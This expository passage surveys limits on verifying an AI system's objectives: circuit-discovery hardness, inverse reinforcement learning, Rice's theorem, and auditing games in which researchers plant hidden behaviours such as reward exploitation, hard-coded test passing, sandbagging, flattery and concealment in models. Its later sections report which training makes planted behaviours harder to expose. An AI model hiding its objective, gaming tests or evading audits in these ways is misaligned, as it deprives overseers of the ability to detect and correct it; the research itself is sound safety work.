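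The basic problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is finding a *sufficient circuit*. Given a network, one input and a number u, the task is to decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons, on its own, gives the same output on that input as the whole network. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, so the problem is in NP, and they prove that it is NP-complete. The global version requires the circuit to match the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because a mismatch could occur on any of exponentially many inputs. This version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger than NP.

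These problems can be so hard because networks can compute logical operations. If a and b are 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that computes max(a + b − 1, 0) outputs "a and b", and 1 − a is "not a". A network can therefore compute any Boolean formula. Barceló, Monet and colleagues had already used this fact in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) to study how hard it is to explain a network's decisions.

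A search that removes one neuron at a time can keep neurons that a network's answer doesn't need. Suppose that on some input three neurons contribute 8, 5 and −5 to a total, and that the later layers output "yes" if the total is between 7 and 9. The neuron that contributes 8 is enough for a "yes". But removing any one of the three changes the total to 0, 3 or 13 and the output to "no", so the search keeps all three unless it can remove 5 and −5 together. In a larger network, any subset of neurons may have to be removed at once, and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

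*Circuit ablation* is instead the problem of finding at most u neurons whose removal from the full network changes its output. In the example, removing any one of the three neurons is enough, even the one that contributes 5, which is not in the smallest sufficient circuit. *Circuit patching* is the problem of finding a small set of neurons whose activations on an input y, when copied into the network's runs on a list of other inputs, make it give the same answer as on y. Both problems are NP-complete for a given input or list of inputs.

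Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. The same is true of ablation and patching. Allowing the algorithm to use randomness, or to fail on a small number of inputs, does not help. Keeping the network shallow does not help either, since Adolfi and colleagues show that an algorithm whose running time explodes only with the number of layers is unlikely to exist.

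Some queries are easy. To find the neurons that respond strongly to every picture of a cat in a collection and weakly to every other picture, one can run the network on all the pictures and check each neuron separately. One can also easily find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, a weaker kind of sufficient circuit that reproduces the output and contains a neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain superfluous neurons. The method is to list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The full network gives the right output and, apart from trivial cases, an empty one does not, so some single removal must change the output. Binary search finds such a removal in about 20 runs for a million neurons.

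Adolfi and colleagues think that existing tools for circuit discovery, which remove components one at a time whenever doing so changes little, are in effect solving this easier problem. That would help explain why researchers often find circuits that match a network on the test data but not on other inputs. They read the evidence up to 2025 as weighing against the possibility that trained networks have a structure that makes the hard queries easy in practice.

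According to *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), finding the smallest group of neurons that suffices for a behaviour in a model of a biological circuit is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if the group may exceed the minimum size by a logarithmic factor. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers, despite the computation they require, to find circuits with provable properties in vision models.

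Even a perfect circuit is only a list of neurons, so researchers still have to work out what the neurons compute and whether that amounts to an objective.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make a system's behaviour in a known environment optimal, without examining the network's internals. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, just as a stable system can have many Lyapunov functions.

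A robot in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay or switch rooms at each step. It receives a reward a for each step in A and b for each step in B, with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. If it always goes from A to B and stays in B, its behaviour is optimal exactly when b ≥ a. The reward pairs (a, b) = (0, 1), (−5, 3) and (7, 7) are therefore equally consistent with this behaviour, but they can lead to different choices when the environment changes. If each move carries a small penalty, a robot with rewards (7, 7) stays in A, while one with (0, 1) still moves to B, provided that later rewards are not discounted too heavily.

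A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) concludes that a sensible method should return the whole set of rewards that fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much data this takes. With S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps, an allowed error ε and a probability δ of failure, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

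(H³SA/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Finding just one suitable reward may take less data. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a method that needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples for n states and k actions.

These theorems concern the number of samples, and neither implies that the computation is hard. When the states can be listed and the transition probabilities are known, the condition that a behaviour is optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, like b ≥ a above, and a linear program solves them in polynomial time. But the list of states can be too long to write down. A warehouse with 100 objects, each in one of two places, has about 10³⁰ states.

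Methods for large environments therefore guess a reward, compute the best behaviour for it, compare this with the observed behaviour and adjust the guess. Each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes to reduce the computation per round by changing the reward without changing the optimal behaviour. The method adds γφ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward, where φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −φ(starting state), which no action can affect. Every choice of φ therefore gives another reward that fits the observed behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot identify the reward.

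All this assumes that the system acts optimally for its reward. A trained network makes mistakes, and one that conceals its objective behaves under observation as if it had a different one.

### Rice's theorem and machines that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) separates *outer alignment*, which means stating the right objective, from *inner alignment*, which means that the trained system pursues it. The paper assumes that outer alignment is solved, so that a computable judge function can approve or reject each output, and applies Rice's theorem to inner alignment.

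Melo and colleagues also give a direct argument, modelled on the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A model that contains a supposedly infallible verifier can run it on the model's own code and then act contrary to the verdict.

Every verifier fails on some system, but that system may be one that nobody would build except to defeat the verifier. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, made this point in reply to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that reduced the halting problem to the safety of AI systems. The response argued that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

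Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection and assumed that a superintelligent system could run any program as a subroutine. CSER answered that designers can build a system that does not. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a person with paper and pencil can also carry out any program, as CSER notes, and this does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER grants that programs can be too complex to predict in practice.

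*Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, adds that the theorem covers only the function a program computes. It does not cover, for example, whether a program halts within five steps, which can be decided by running it for five steps. The theorem also does not rule out algorithms that confirm one of the two answers. With a computable judge, one can confirm misalignment by running the system on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until the judge rejects an output, but no such search can confirm alignment over unlimited inputs in general.

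Melo and colleagues agree that the argument depends on the word "arbitrary", and they propose building systems for which the question can be answered. Their method starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it, so every system assembled from them has the property too. This works for halting, because a finite stack of layers that each take a fixed number of steps also takes a fixed number of steps. Alignment is harder, because a judge may approve each of two messages and still reject their combined effect. Melo and colleagues warn that a guarantee for one output of a language model does not extend to an agent that calls the model in a loop.

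Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. If its inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, one can in principle check all 2^L of them. The limit on the inputs is essential, although the paper sometimes reads as if halting were enough. They suggest a practical limit of something like 2⁸⁰ possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000. At a billion checks per second, 2⁸⁰ would still take one machine 38 million years.

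Melo and colleagues' less demanding alternative is a filter. The judge examines each output while the system runs, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This works for every model that halts and doesn't require knowing the model's objective. Its weakness is the judge, which they call the main difficulty.

They also suggest rewarding the system with U = R − αe^(βt), which subtracts a penalty that grows with time. If R never exceeds 100, α = 1 and β = 0.01, the penalty exceeds any possible reward from step 461, and stopping becomes the better choice. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises U, and inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system maximises the objective its designers chose. A counter that cuts the system off after a set number of steps works whatever the system maximises.

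Gumbau Mezquita raises the self-modification objection specifically against this proposal. Melo and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They state that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Experiments called *auditing games* can test whether people are able to find a hidden objective in practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another group, which does not know the property, tries to discover it. For a 2025 game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal that this was its objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

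Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors adopted, in which they prompted the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it can still reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

Such games need skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer, and people learn little about one model from a game played on another. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, players had to find the models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and the models' answers alone were not enough to identify them.

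Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, writing code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected results, and giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback.

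Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every copy not to confess. One version of this training used only examples of discreet answers, and the other also penalised confessions, which made the models harder to expose.

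The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The investigator did 896 runs with each set of tools, 16 per target.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
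| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and sampling of the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and forced openings for the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

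The three techniques in the middle of the table gave no improvement when the investigator had to write its own prompts, at 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. The same techniques performed best of all when a helper model produced many varied prompts.

Tools that read the network's activations did worse than these, though they sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this by chat alone in 1 of 16 runs. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, pointed to features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then succeeded in 8 of 16. Using forced openings with a helper model, the investigator succeeded in 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no tool that read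 activations helped. But when it had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models pushed toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other cases it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. Lyapunov functions are also usually easier to check than to find.

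The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had seen only discreet examples. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing. On these latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

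### Worst cases and planted cases

The hardness theorems do not explain these failures. The best tools in the benchmark do not examine neurons, so the difficulty of finding a smallest circuit does not affect them, and some of the missed behaviours were visible in text the investigator had read. The successes do not contradict the theorems either, because the theorems concern worst cases and the 14 behaviours that researchers thought of are not worst cases.

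Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any resource-limited verification method that never rejects correct evidence, some self-modifying system passes at every stage while continually violating the property being checked. This result bears more directly on audits, but it is also a worst case and does not estimate how often an audit misses a violation.

The benchmark gives such an estimate only for models like those in it. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58 per cent of such behaviours and finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has one falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects only 22 per cent, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. Which detection rate applies to a new model depends on how the model acquired its behaviour, which the auditor does not know.

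Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than objectives that develop over the whole of training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a network's activations, whereas an objective that develops throughout training may be spread more widely. Some auditing methods also require a version of the model from before the extra training, without the behaviour, for comparison. Most of the planted properties are habits, such as flattery or inventing citations, and listing a model's habits does not by itself identify an objective.

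The benchmark counts a run as a success if one of the ten guesses is right, which the graders can judge because they know the answer. An auditor of a real model would also have to find out which of the ten, if any, is true. Even in the benchmark, some guesses marked wrong may describe real faults, because Llama had quirks of its own before anyone planted a behaviour in it, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them.
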